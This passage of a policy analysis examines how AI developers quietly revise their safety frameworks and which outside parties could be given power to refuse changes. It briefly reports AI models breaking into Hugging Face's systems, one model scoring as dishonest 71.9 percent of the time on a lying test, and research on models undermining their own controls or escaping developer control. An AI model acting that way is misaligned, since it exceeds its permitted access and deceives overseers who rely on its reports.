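Outsiders will find the text of the next framework easier to judge. In a revision based on experience, OpenAI would set a specific Critical standard, keep its promise to halt when a model does not meet it, and say whether Astra would have passed. If OpenAI replaces the halt with a general duty to manage risk, or makes it depend on rivals accepting the collective action on pacing that OpenAI now advocates, the sceptical reading will look more plausible. The threshold for AI self-improvement is especially worth checking, because a halt at that threshold would stop OpenAI from developing the models that could speed up its own research.

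## How twelve developers changed their frameworks and what they disclosed

To find out what changes in OpenAI's next framework, readers will have to compare it with the current one or rely on OpenAI's own description of the changes. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of developers' frameworks and found that readers could fully identify only about a third of the material changes from the developers' own descriptions.

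### What counts as a change

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one, along with whatever they published about each revision, such as a change log or a blog post. By September 2026, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA were still on their first labelled version. The other seven had made nineteen revisions between them, and Zhu traced twelve of these in detail.

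Zhu compared the older and newer texts one commitment at a time. A commitment is any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, whether strongly ("we will test every model") or weakly ("we may consult experts"). For each commitment in the older text, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it somewhere less binding. Zhu then looked for new commitments.

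A change is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
- how strong the obligation is
- what the developer will disclose
- what follows from a test result

Replacing "we will test" with "we aim to test" is a material change, but renumbering the paragraph is not. Dropping an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including" but not if it begins with "for example", because examples only illustrate a rule. Zhu counts a commitment as weakened if it becomes stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

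Zhu then asked what someone who read only the developer's account would learn about each material change. A change is announced if the reader would learn that this commitment, or an identifiable group containing it, had changed in this direction. It is partly announced if the reader would learn which commitment or group had changed but not how. Otherwise it is silent. If M is the number of material changes, P the number partly announced and S the number silent, then

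strict silent revision rate = (S + P) ÷ M

lenient silent revision rate = S ÷ M.

When OpenAI replaced the beta version of its framework with version 2, it published a change log with twelve items. Zhu found 42 material changes, of which 18 were announced, 14 partly announced and 10 silent. The strict rate is therefore (10 + 14) ÷ 42 = 0.57 and the lenient rate is 10 ÷ 42 = 0.24. OpenAI listed its new exception for other developers' conduct, so that change counts as announced. But in the beta it had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. Version 2 leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items mentions this change.

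### How much the developers left out

Eight of the twelve revisions that Zhu traced came with some account of the changes. Together they contain 392 material changes, of which 252 (64 percent) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30 percent) on the lenient one. The 134 changes that were silent only on the strict reading (about a third of the total) were partly announced, meaning that the developer pointed to the right part of the document but did not explain what had changed there.

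| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened, removed or moved, as a share of changes to existing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 93% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 38% |
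| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 46% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | No account | No account | 65% |

Longer accounts were not much better. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0, but readers could not have used them to fully identify 58 of its 86 material changes. For example, they would not have learned that Anthropic had stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Itemised change logs did slightly better than prose, with a strict rate of 0.61 against 0.70, but the comparison covers only eight revisions, so the difference could easily be chance.

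A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, gives the developer much less choice about what to disclose. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, though not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu excluded the changes in these five revisions from the 392 because a redline shows every edit by definition, but traced one revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, as a check. The redline marked all five material changes in that revision, while Anthropic's written summaries fully identified only three.

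Zhu also found an early change to Anthropic's promise to pause. In October 2024, the company wrote in version 2.0 of its framework that if it could not put the required ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". This weakened the promise, though Anthropic still planned to pause training in some cases. Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

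### More weakening, and more text

Across all twelve revisions, developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of these (75 percent) weakened or removed a commitment or moved it somewhere less binding. The share stays between 67 and 78 percent when any one developer is left out, so no single company accounts for it. In three revisions, however, most of the changes strengthened commitments. These were Google DeepMind's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, Meta's move to version 2, and xAI's December 2025 revision, which changed only four existing commitments.

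The 75 percent figure for weakenings also excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's version 2. If we include them, weakenings make up 48 percent of all material changes. New commitments can be weak or strong, so the lower figure does not show that the frameworks stayed about as strict overall. But readers who take the 75 percent to cover everything developers did will get too bleak a picture.

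Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the updated frameworks of five leading developers as fuller, but adds that they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute concluded that the largest companies had weakened key commitments as their models became more powerful.

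Developers were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 130 of 187 weakenings were silent (70 percent), compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52 percent). On the lenient reading, the rates are nearly equal, at 33 percent for weakenings and 30 percent for strengthenings. Developers therefore omitted both kinds of change about equally often, but when they mentioned a change, they were more likely to make its direction clear if it strengthened the commitment. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 is the most extreme case. It has the lowest strict rate of the eight, and the company fully announced eight of its ten strengthenings but none of its six weakenings.

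### Google DeepMind and xAI

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could see how the changes affected the scores.

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind set a threshold for models that made AI progress substantially faster than in 2020 to 2024, "e.g. 2x". In version 3.0, published in September 2025, it compared progress only with "historical rates". An outsider could have tried to calculate whether the rate of progress had doubled, but would now have to guess which years Google DeepMind meant and how much faster progress must be to meet the threshold. Zhu notes that the company had announced it was "sharpening"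 its thresholds.

Stelling and colleagues list several other changes in version 3.0. Google DeepMind had promised to update its safety cases, the documents that argue a model is safe enough, through red-teaming and new threat analysis, but now said that it "may" update them if it deemed this necessary. It replaced the names of three internal councils that might review its decisions with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". It also added a provision for considering how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Each change gave the company more room to decide later. The company did not fully announce any of the weakenings that Zhu found in version 3.0.

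xAI disclosed even less, publishing no account of any of its four revisions. Its *Draft Risk Management Framework* (2025) described what the company "would" do, including having outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that by August 2025 xAI had changed many of these statements to say what it "may" do. For example, it had planned to notify law enforcement immediately in some situations, but now said only that it might. The February text was explicitly a draft, so revising it is less serious than breaking a settled promise. But xAI had publicly presented the draft as an indication of its plans, and it did not explain why those plans had changed.

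The August version did contain one clear numerical limit, which barred xAI from deploying a model that was dishonest at least half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In June 2026 it replaced the limit with a general promise to judge whether each risk was acceptable, "incorporating a margin of security".

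Zhu rightly counts this as a weakening, because nobody outside xAI can calculate whether a risk is acceptable. But the public may have lost little protection. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* had already objected that MASK had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. Weakening a poor rule can even be sensible if a better one replaces it, but xAI's replacement was harder to check. The revised framework also leaves other decisions to xAI's discretion. For instance, xAI (2026) promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, but says only that it "may" run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model.

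### Meta and Microsoft

Meta was much more open about its largest concession. In the change log of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, Meta wrote that its response to a model at the Critical threshold had changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and at the High threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A reader could learn from these two changes alone that Meta had given itself a way to proceed.

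The revision also made some requirements stricter. Meta previously applied its thresholds to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now applies them to models that would "substantially contribute" to one. If a Meta model gave terrorists useful help with a biological weapon, but two rival models offered the same help, Meta's model would probably not have met the old standard but could meet the new one. Meta also added loss of control as a risk, named the executives responsible for decisions and promised to publish reports on the risks of its models. More models may therefore trigger a response, but that response is less likely to be a halt.

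Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published the next day, called the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". That is a fair description of the framework's scope and reporting, but not of the change from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Someone who read only the opening of the announcement would have got a different impression from someone who read the change log on the framework's last page.

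Microsoft's revision of February 2026 was smaller but had the highest silent revision rate. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and changed this to at least every twelve. Its six-item list of changes described this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". "Adjusting" could equally have meant more frequent discussions, so Zhu counts the change as partly announced. Another item was "Other edits and additions for clarity and transparency", from which readers can't tell where to look. Only three of Microsoft's 21 material changes were fully announced.

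Naver also dropped a numerical threshold, and disclosed that it had done so. Its framework had called for tests every quarter, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. In July 2026 it replaced those tests with assessments before launch and further evaluations afterwards, and explained in a press release that it would consider context, use and impact rather than performance alone.

Stelling and colleagues contrast Google DeepMind's and xAI's revisions with Anthropic's version 3.0, for which Anthropic gave extensive public reasons. They argue that without a change log and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or merely relaxed its standards. Zhu's figures for version 3.0 show that reasons alone are not enough. Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped its promise to pause, but anyone judging the whole revision would still have had to find most of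 the smaller changes themselves.

### Edits without a new version

Developers sometimes replace a framework without giving it a new version number or date. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most only corrected spelling, links or formatting, but two changes that Meta made in March 2025 were material. The first version 1.1 of Meta's framework covered models that would match or exceed the most advanced ones, while the second version 1.1 covered only those that would exceed them. A developer that always stayed level with its rivals would have fallen outside the new wording. Meta also changed what would trigger its promise not to release a model.

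Meta's later change log quotes the March wording as if it were original, and lists nothing between the original framework and version 2. To establish what Meta first promised, a reader would need their own saved copy or one from a web archive.

Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes. It lists the changes across the framework's four versions but has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot compare the versions to check the list.

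The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, records changes to their policies, including unannounced ones, in a public log called Watchtower. *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*, from All Global News, reports that the group noticed Anthropic had deleted from its website commitments made under the Biden administration, including research on bias and discrimination. These commitments were separate from Anthropic's safety framework, but the episode shows that an outside monitor can bring an unannounced edit to press attention.

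Watchtower also covers disputes about whether companies followed rules they had not changed. In February 2026, Google released an update to its Deep Think system that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, Google first pointed to its evaluations of the older model, then said it had also run additional ones. Comparing versions of the framework would not have revealed this problem, so monitors need to check the company's conduct as well as the text.

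### How far to trust the figures

Language models did most of the coding for Zhu's study. A version of Claude made the first decisions on 710 entries, and Zhu, who had designed the rules, reviewed 244 of them individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. Claude then coded the entries three more times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 on which any of these runs disagreed with the existing decision. No other person coded the documents independently. All the models were made by Anthropic, whose two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. There is no sign that this biased the results, but human coders or another company's models would be a more independent check.

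Re-examining the disputed entries lowered the strict rate only from 67 to 64 percent but cut the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent, mostly because Zhu decided that many supposedly silent changes were partly announced. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty entries. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and on the direction of those changes. Agreement on whether developers had announced them was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. The strict rate is therefore more stable than the lenient rate, and small differences between companies mean little.

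The rates also depend on how finely we divide a document. Suppose a developer loosens one paragraph on testing and describes one of the changes in its log. The developer announced everything if we count the paragraph as a single commitment, but two of the three changes may be silent if we count it as three. When Zhu grouped changes by section and treated a section as announced if any change in it was, the strict rate fell from 64 to 49 percent, meaning that about half of the changed sections still contained no fully announced change. The lenient rate fell from 30 to 20 percent.

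Zhu also gives every material change the same weight, so removing a promise to halt development counts the same as holding a review meeting every year instead of every six months. Anthropic and Meta both announced their most consequential recent retreats, so the share of changes that went unannounced might be smaller if important changes counted for more. Some of the weighted total would probably still be unannounced, because Anthropic changed its pause commitment in 2024 without announcing it.

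The evidence that developers disclose weakenings less clearly than strengthenings comes from only eight revisions. By a standard statistical test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time, but the test treats all the changes as independent, and changes in the same revision usually share a change log and its authors. It is safer to compare whole revisions. The gap runs in the same direction in seven of the eight, and if each direction were equally likely, at least seven would do so about 3.5 percent of the time. But OpenAI strengthened only two commitments, and in Anthropic's version 3.0 the gap is just 77 against 75 percent. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

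We also have nothing to compare these rates with. Banks, hospitals and social media companies revise policies too, but nobody has measured in the same way how many of their changes they announce. A strict rate of 64 percent might be unusually high or ordinary.

The figures also do not show that anyone meant to hide anything. Zhu considers an explanation from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster, which found that specialisation kept anyone at NASA from seeing the whole problem. Staff who write a change log may likewise describe the main themes of a revision and overlook many individual edits. This would explain why the logs are patchy but not why weakenings are harder to spot. That pattern could arise because organisations want to look good, or because staff are more enthusiastic about the new safeguards they have built. Stelling and colleagues add that a company may strengthen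 its internal practices while simplifying its public document.

### What it is worth to be noticed

A loss of goodwill can deter a developer from weakening its pledge only if somebody notices. In the earlier reputation example, that loss was worth 18. If outsiders notice a revision with probability q, the condition for keeping the pledge becomes

g ≤ q × δr ÷ (1 − δ).

Suppose people notice only the changes that a developer fully announces, which is 36 percent of them on Zhu's strict reading. The expected penalty falls to 0.36 × 18, or about 6.5, and a pledge that held when the gain was 10 now fails. If a partial announcement, such as a vague line in a change log, is enough to make critics look up the details, they notice 70 percent of changes, the penalty is 12.6, and the pledge holds.

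These percentages are only illustrations, because people can discover changes that a developer never mentioned. Watchdogs compare texts and look hardest at the most important passages. But late discovery reduces the penalty. If outsiders notice a change two years after it happens, the developer discounts the loss of 18 to about 14.6 when it makes the revision, and it may already have released the model it would have held back under the old text before anyone notices.

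Better disclosure would also help outsiders punish the revisions that deserve it. With a full list of changes, they could welcome Meta's broader threshold and criticise its new response to Critical models. Developers would then risk less criticism for fixing a bad test and more for quietly dropping a good one.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Existing laws on revisions mostly require reasons or a general description, which a developer can supply without identifying each change. Zhu would accept a redline as a simple way to comply, but a redline marks trivial edits as prominently as important ones. In Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, six of the fifteen marked passages were purely editorial, and Anthropic did not say anywhere whether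 two of the five material changes strengthened or weakened its commitments.

A list and a redline would work better together. Readers could use the list to find the changes that matter and the redline to check whether the developer had left any out. Developers would still have to decide which changes were material, and might disagree with critics about whether a change that both broadens and softens a rule weakens it. But an omission would be easy to show, because the edit would appear in the redline and not in the list.

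The proposal would make retreats easier to see but would not stop a developer that was willing to accept the criticism. Meta announced its own retreat, and the new rule took effect anyway.

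## Who could be given the power to refuse a change

Meta's new rule took effect because nobody outside the company could refuse it. We can ask four questions about each candidate for that power. Does the developer need their consent? Would they be worse off if the developer weakened its promise? Could the developer pay or pressure them into agreeing? Would they see the change in time to stop it? None of the existing candidates does well on all four.

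| Candidate | Must consent? | Loses from a weaker promise? | Can be paid or pressed? | Sees the change in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board | Yes | Often gains | May need no persuading | Yes |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | No, only consulted | Has no shares to gain from | Hard to pay | Yes |
| Rival developer with a matching pledge | If the pledge says so | Not if both weaken | Yes, with a release of its own | Sometimes |
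| State of California | No | Its residents may | By lobbying | Up to 30 days late |
| European Commission | No, but it can act afterwards | Its residents may | By lobbying | Within days |
| Federal Trade Commission | Only under a legal order | Consumers may | By lobbying | Usually afterwards |
| Evaluators working inside a developer | No | Their reputation may suffer | They depend on access | Sometimes |

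### The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still propose amendments, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board can therefore veto an amendment, but its members may gain if the amendment releases the company from a commitment.

The Trust would be a better counterparty. Its trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its managers and investors, according to Anthropic (2026). They choose their own successors. As the entry game showed, a body with only a modest interest in a promise can protect it if nobody can buy its consent.

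Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It also required Anthropic to brief the Trust regularly. These changes help the Trust and the public learn about risks, but don't let the Trust refuse an amendment.

The policy gives the Trust one veto. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a dangerous model mainly because rivals' models already pose similar risks, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. This lets the Trust reject the kind of argument that developers are most likely to use under competitive pressure. But Anthropic's managers judge whether the argument plays "a major role" in their decision, and the board could delete the requirement after merely consulting the Trust.

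The Trust's greatest power is over the board's membership. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the arrangement in early October, before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The Trust could elect four of the seven directors, and nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation let shareholders overrule it. But one of those four seats was vacant, so the Trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. Those three could not have blocked an amendment by voting together, because the chief executive, who proposes amendments, also broke ties. If the Trust had filled the vacant seat, its four directors could have blocked one.

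Even then, directors may not vote as the Trust would like. The agreement governing the Trust is also secret, and loops presumes that the agreement lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust. The balance of power may have changed since. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the company's stock market filing created five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale.

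Anthropic could make the Trust a counterparty by requiring its consent to any amendment that weakens the policy. The requirement would have to be somewhere the board could not remove it alone. The certificate of incorporation that loops described already had one such protection, because converting the Trust's special share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent.

OpenAI has made a comparable promise to state officials who can enforce it. In October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure, it agreed that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could halt the release of a model. The committee is still part of OpenAI, and its power concerns releases more than the wording of the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI would presumably have to go back to the two states before removing that power, whereas it can rewrite the framework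 without doing so.

### Rivals who can release each other

Developers could also promise one another to pause, and agree that none may change its pledge without the others' consent. Rivals have the expertise to judge each other's excuses and a strong reason to object if one of them gets ahead. But they may all prefer to drop the promise together.

Suppose two labs each get 4 if both pause and 6 if both proceed, and the public loses 10 if both proceed.

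| | Lab A | Lab B | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Both proceed | 6 | 6 | −10 | 2 |

If each lab can veto changes to the other's pledge to pause, the two labs can still agree to release each other. Each lab gains 2 and neither breaks its word, but the public loses 10, so the total payoff falls from 8 to 2. If a body acting for the public also had a veto, it would want at least 10 in return for its consent. The labs gain only 4 between them, so they could not offer enough, and the pause would hold.

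The labs' vetoes are still useful against one lab acting alone. Suppose a lab that proceeds while the other pauses gets 7 and leaves the other with 0. Lab A would gain 3 by going ahead, but Lab B would lose 4, so Lab A's gain would be too small to compensate Lab B for consenting. Mutual pledges can also hold if the labs fear a race. If each would get only 3 when both proceed, neither would want a joint release, and the pledge would give each the assurance it needed to pause.

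Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed shared limits of this kind on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they cite human control of the future as a reason to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes the two principles. The first calls for "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI becomes, and the second would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold.

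Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposed limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But OpenAI does not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

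OpenAI argues that careful developers would fall behind without shared rules, and says its own September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Mutual vetoes could help in this case, where one lab would gain by going ahead alone. They would not help if every leading developer came to think a limit was too strict. If the developers themselves decided when to loosen it, they could release each other and describe the change as the evolution they had planned.

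A developer that had to demonstrate its safeguards to a sceptical outsider could fail, so Downes goes too far in calling the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But OpenAI has not said who the outsider would be. It says that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, which suggests a role for the public but does not yet identify a body that could refuse on the public's behalf.

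In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for common measurements and incident reporting, which would make it easier to see what rivals were doing. Because a perplexity score depends on the text the model has to predict, developers would have to test on the same text and keep it out of their training data.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

Governments are better placed than rivals to act for the public, but existing laws give them little control over amendments. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need the state's approval. A developer could therefore change a rule, release a model under the new version and publish its reasons three weeks later.

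The penalty of up to $1 million applies to each breach of the framework and each materially false or misleading statement about compliance. The law requires a framework to cover certain topics, such as how the developer assesses its models and uses outside evaluators, but it sets no minimum level of safety and does not forbid weaker promises.

Making only the current text enforceable may encourage weaker promises. Suppose a developer can promise either to stop 95 percent of dangerous requests or to take "appropriate steps" against them. If its safeguards stop only 90 percent, it has broken the first promise but can probably defend itself under the second, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer one. The duty to publish changes may offset this a little by exposing the developer to criticism, although Zhu found that silent changes did not become less common after the law took effect.

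The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, requires developers that sign it to keep a changelog explaining how and why they have updated their safety frameworks. A developer must give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text of an updated framework within five business days of confirming it. The framework must remain "at least state-of-the-art" and cover four specified risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. These requirements only loosely limit how far a developer can weaken its framework, because developers still set many of their own thresholds and experts can disagree about the state of the art.

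Signing the code is voluntary, but it is one way to meet duties that the EU's AI Act imposes on developers whether or not they sign. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties by restricting a model's access to the market or by fining its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer breaks its own framework, the Commission can count that against it when deciding whether it has met its duties. But the developer can change the framework without the Commission's consent.

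A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises outside the framework it writes for legal compliance, as OpenAI does with its Preparedness Framework. Regulators may then have no power over those promises.

### Deceptive promises and the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about something likely to affect their choices. It could use this power if a developer advertised a safeguard that it had secretly stopped using. An announced revision is much harder to challenge, because the developer is telling the truth about its new policy.

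The FTC has sometimes objected, though, to a company applying a new policy to people who had relied on the old one. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold reading programmes. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then changed its privacy policy and rented out information it had collected under the earlier promise. The FTC treated this as unfair, and the company settled.

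Customers who gave an AI developer their data because of a specific safety promise might have a similar complaint. But this precedent would be a poor fit for most of the people a dangerous model could harm, because they have given the developer nothing and may never have read its framework.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. These inquiries might reveal whether the companies' practices matched their public statements. But an inquiry is not a finding of deception, and neither company needs the FTC's permission to change its framework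 while the inquiries continue.

The FTC could gain the power to refuse a change if an inquiry ended in a settlement. FTC orders often last twenty years, and a company cannot rewrite one by itself. If an order required a developer to keep a particular safeguard, the FTC would become a true counterparty for that safeguard. This could happen only after an investigation, and the FTC's politically appointed commissioners might later agree to relax the order.

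### Letting the government block a model

A government that could block dangerous models directly would depend much less on what developers had promised. A developer that deleted its pause commitment might still have to pause. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress in early December, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

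| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on the pace of capability growth; most measures take 18 months to start |

The default when a regulator does nothing matters a great deal. Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay unreleased until the regulator approved it, so the developer would have to make its case first. If the regulator can only block a model, the developer can release it unless officials notice the danger and act in time. A small or overworked agency would be far more effective if its approval were required, though it could also hold up many harmless models.

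A confidential bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have put more of the burden on the government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a model. The risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

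Requiring a court's approval protects developers from arbitrary or politically motivated orders. But evidence that a risk is imminent may arrive only shortly before the harm, and a court needs time to hear both sides. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, weakening an existing check before the new one had been shown to work. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

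Amodei's November outline for legislation has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. It would let the government block risky training as well as releases. The power to block training would cover dangers that arise before a model reaches customers, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

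Amodei's support for such a law fits the two-lab example. A developer that would lose its lead by pausing alone may sincerely want a government to stop everyone. But a government can be swayed too, since developers can lobby it and officials may want the strongest models for national security. A regulator would be harder to persuade privately if it applied a fixed legal standard and published the reasons for its decisions.

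### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work within a developer and have access to some of the same information as its staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

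Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Altman pledged to do the same with employee-level access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the access as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

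Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but reached the same conclusion about their access. He noted that OpenAI had presented the programme as fulfilling an agreement with the White House and had not mentioned Altman's pledge. The programme may grow into what Altman promised, but for now OpenAI seems to have unilaterally narrowed that promise of outside scrutiny.

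The assessors can still learn a lot. Depending on the project, they may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible. METR can set its own priorities when it studies misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people from Apollo work inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it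 or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

This kind of access could help outsiders tell whether a revision corrects a commitment or weakens it. Suppose a developer drops a safety test, saying that it produces too many false alarms. Readers of the framework can't check this claim, but an evaluator who has seen the test results can. The evaluator might also notice if the developer stops running the test before amending the framework.

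None of the reported terms lets the assessors delay a release or refuse an amendment. Their work may also finish too late to influence a decision. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model. Apollo Research's project lasts four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

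Evaluators may also worry about losing access if they are too critical. Under Anthropic's leaked bill, developers could have paid their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI objected that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. But the bill would have required evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Evaluators are much more useful when they can report directly to someone with the power to refuse a change, such as a regulator or a stronger Long-Term Benefit Trust.

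### Making consent hard to collect

A developer would find it harder to persuade hundreds of counterparties to accept a change than to persuade one. Bolton and Scharfstein (1996), in *Optimal Debt Structure and the Number of Creditors*, studied this effect in corporate borrowing. A manager who can repay a loan may default anyway, hoping that the lender will accept less. If several creditors have to agree, the manager generally has to pay more to settle, so a deliberate default is less attractive.

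But when the firm really has run out of money, having many creditors makes it harder to sell its assets for a good price, because a buyer must bargain with all of them. Bolton and Scharfstein conclude that the best number of creditors depends on how likely each kind of default is. Similarly, a developer could protect a promise against self-serving changes by making it to many parties, but would then struggle to change it for good reasons.

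Another approach is to promise outsiders a payment if the contract changes. In *Renegotiation-Blocking Through Financial Claims*, Boukouras (2014) attributes this proposal to Maskin and Moore (1999). Dewatripont and Maskin warned that the parties could buy off a single outsider, but Boukouras shows that they may not be able to if they don't know how many people are entitled to a payment.

Suppose a developer would gain 30 by weakening a promise, and has given ten people claims that each pay 100 if it does. It offers to buy every claim for 0.1, and will go ahead only if it gets all ten. A holder who refuses stops the revision and receives nothing, so all ten sell, and the developer spends 1 to gain 30.

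Suppose the developer does not know whether there are ten claims or eleven. After buying ten, it cannot tell whether another holder is waiting to collect 100. If it thinks the chance is one in two, revising would cost it another 50 on average, more than it would gain, so it keeps its promise. A holder who expected the revision to go ahead would also rather wait for 100 than sell for 0.1, which gives the developer more reason to suspect that one is waiting.

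Boukouras suggests that the parties could create this uncertainty by printing many claims, destroying some without counting them and handing out the rest. The parties might try to revise the contract secretly. But if court hearings are public, suing to enforce the secret deal would alert the claim holders, so the parties could not rely on it.

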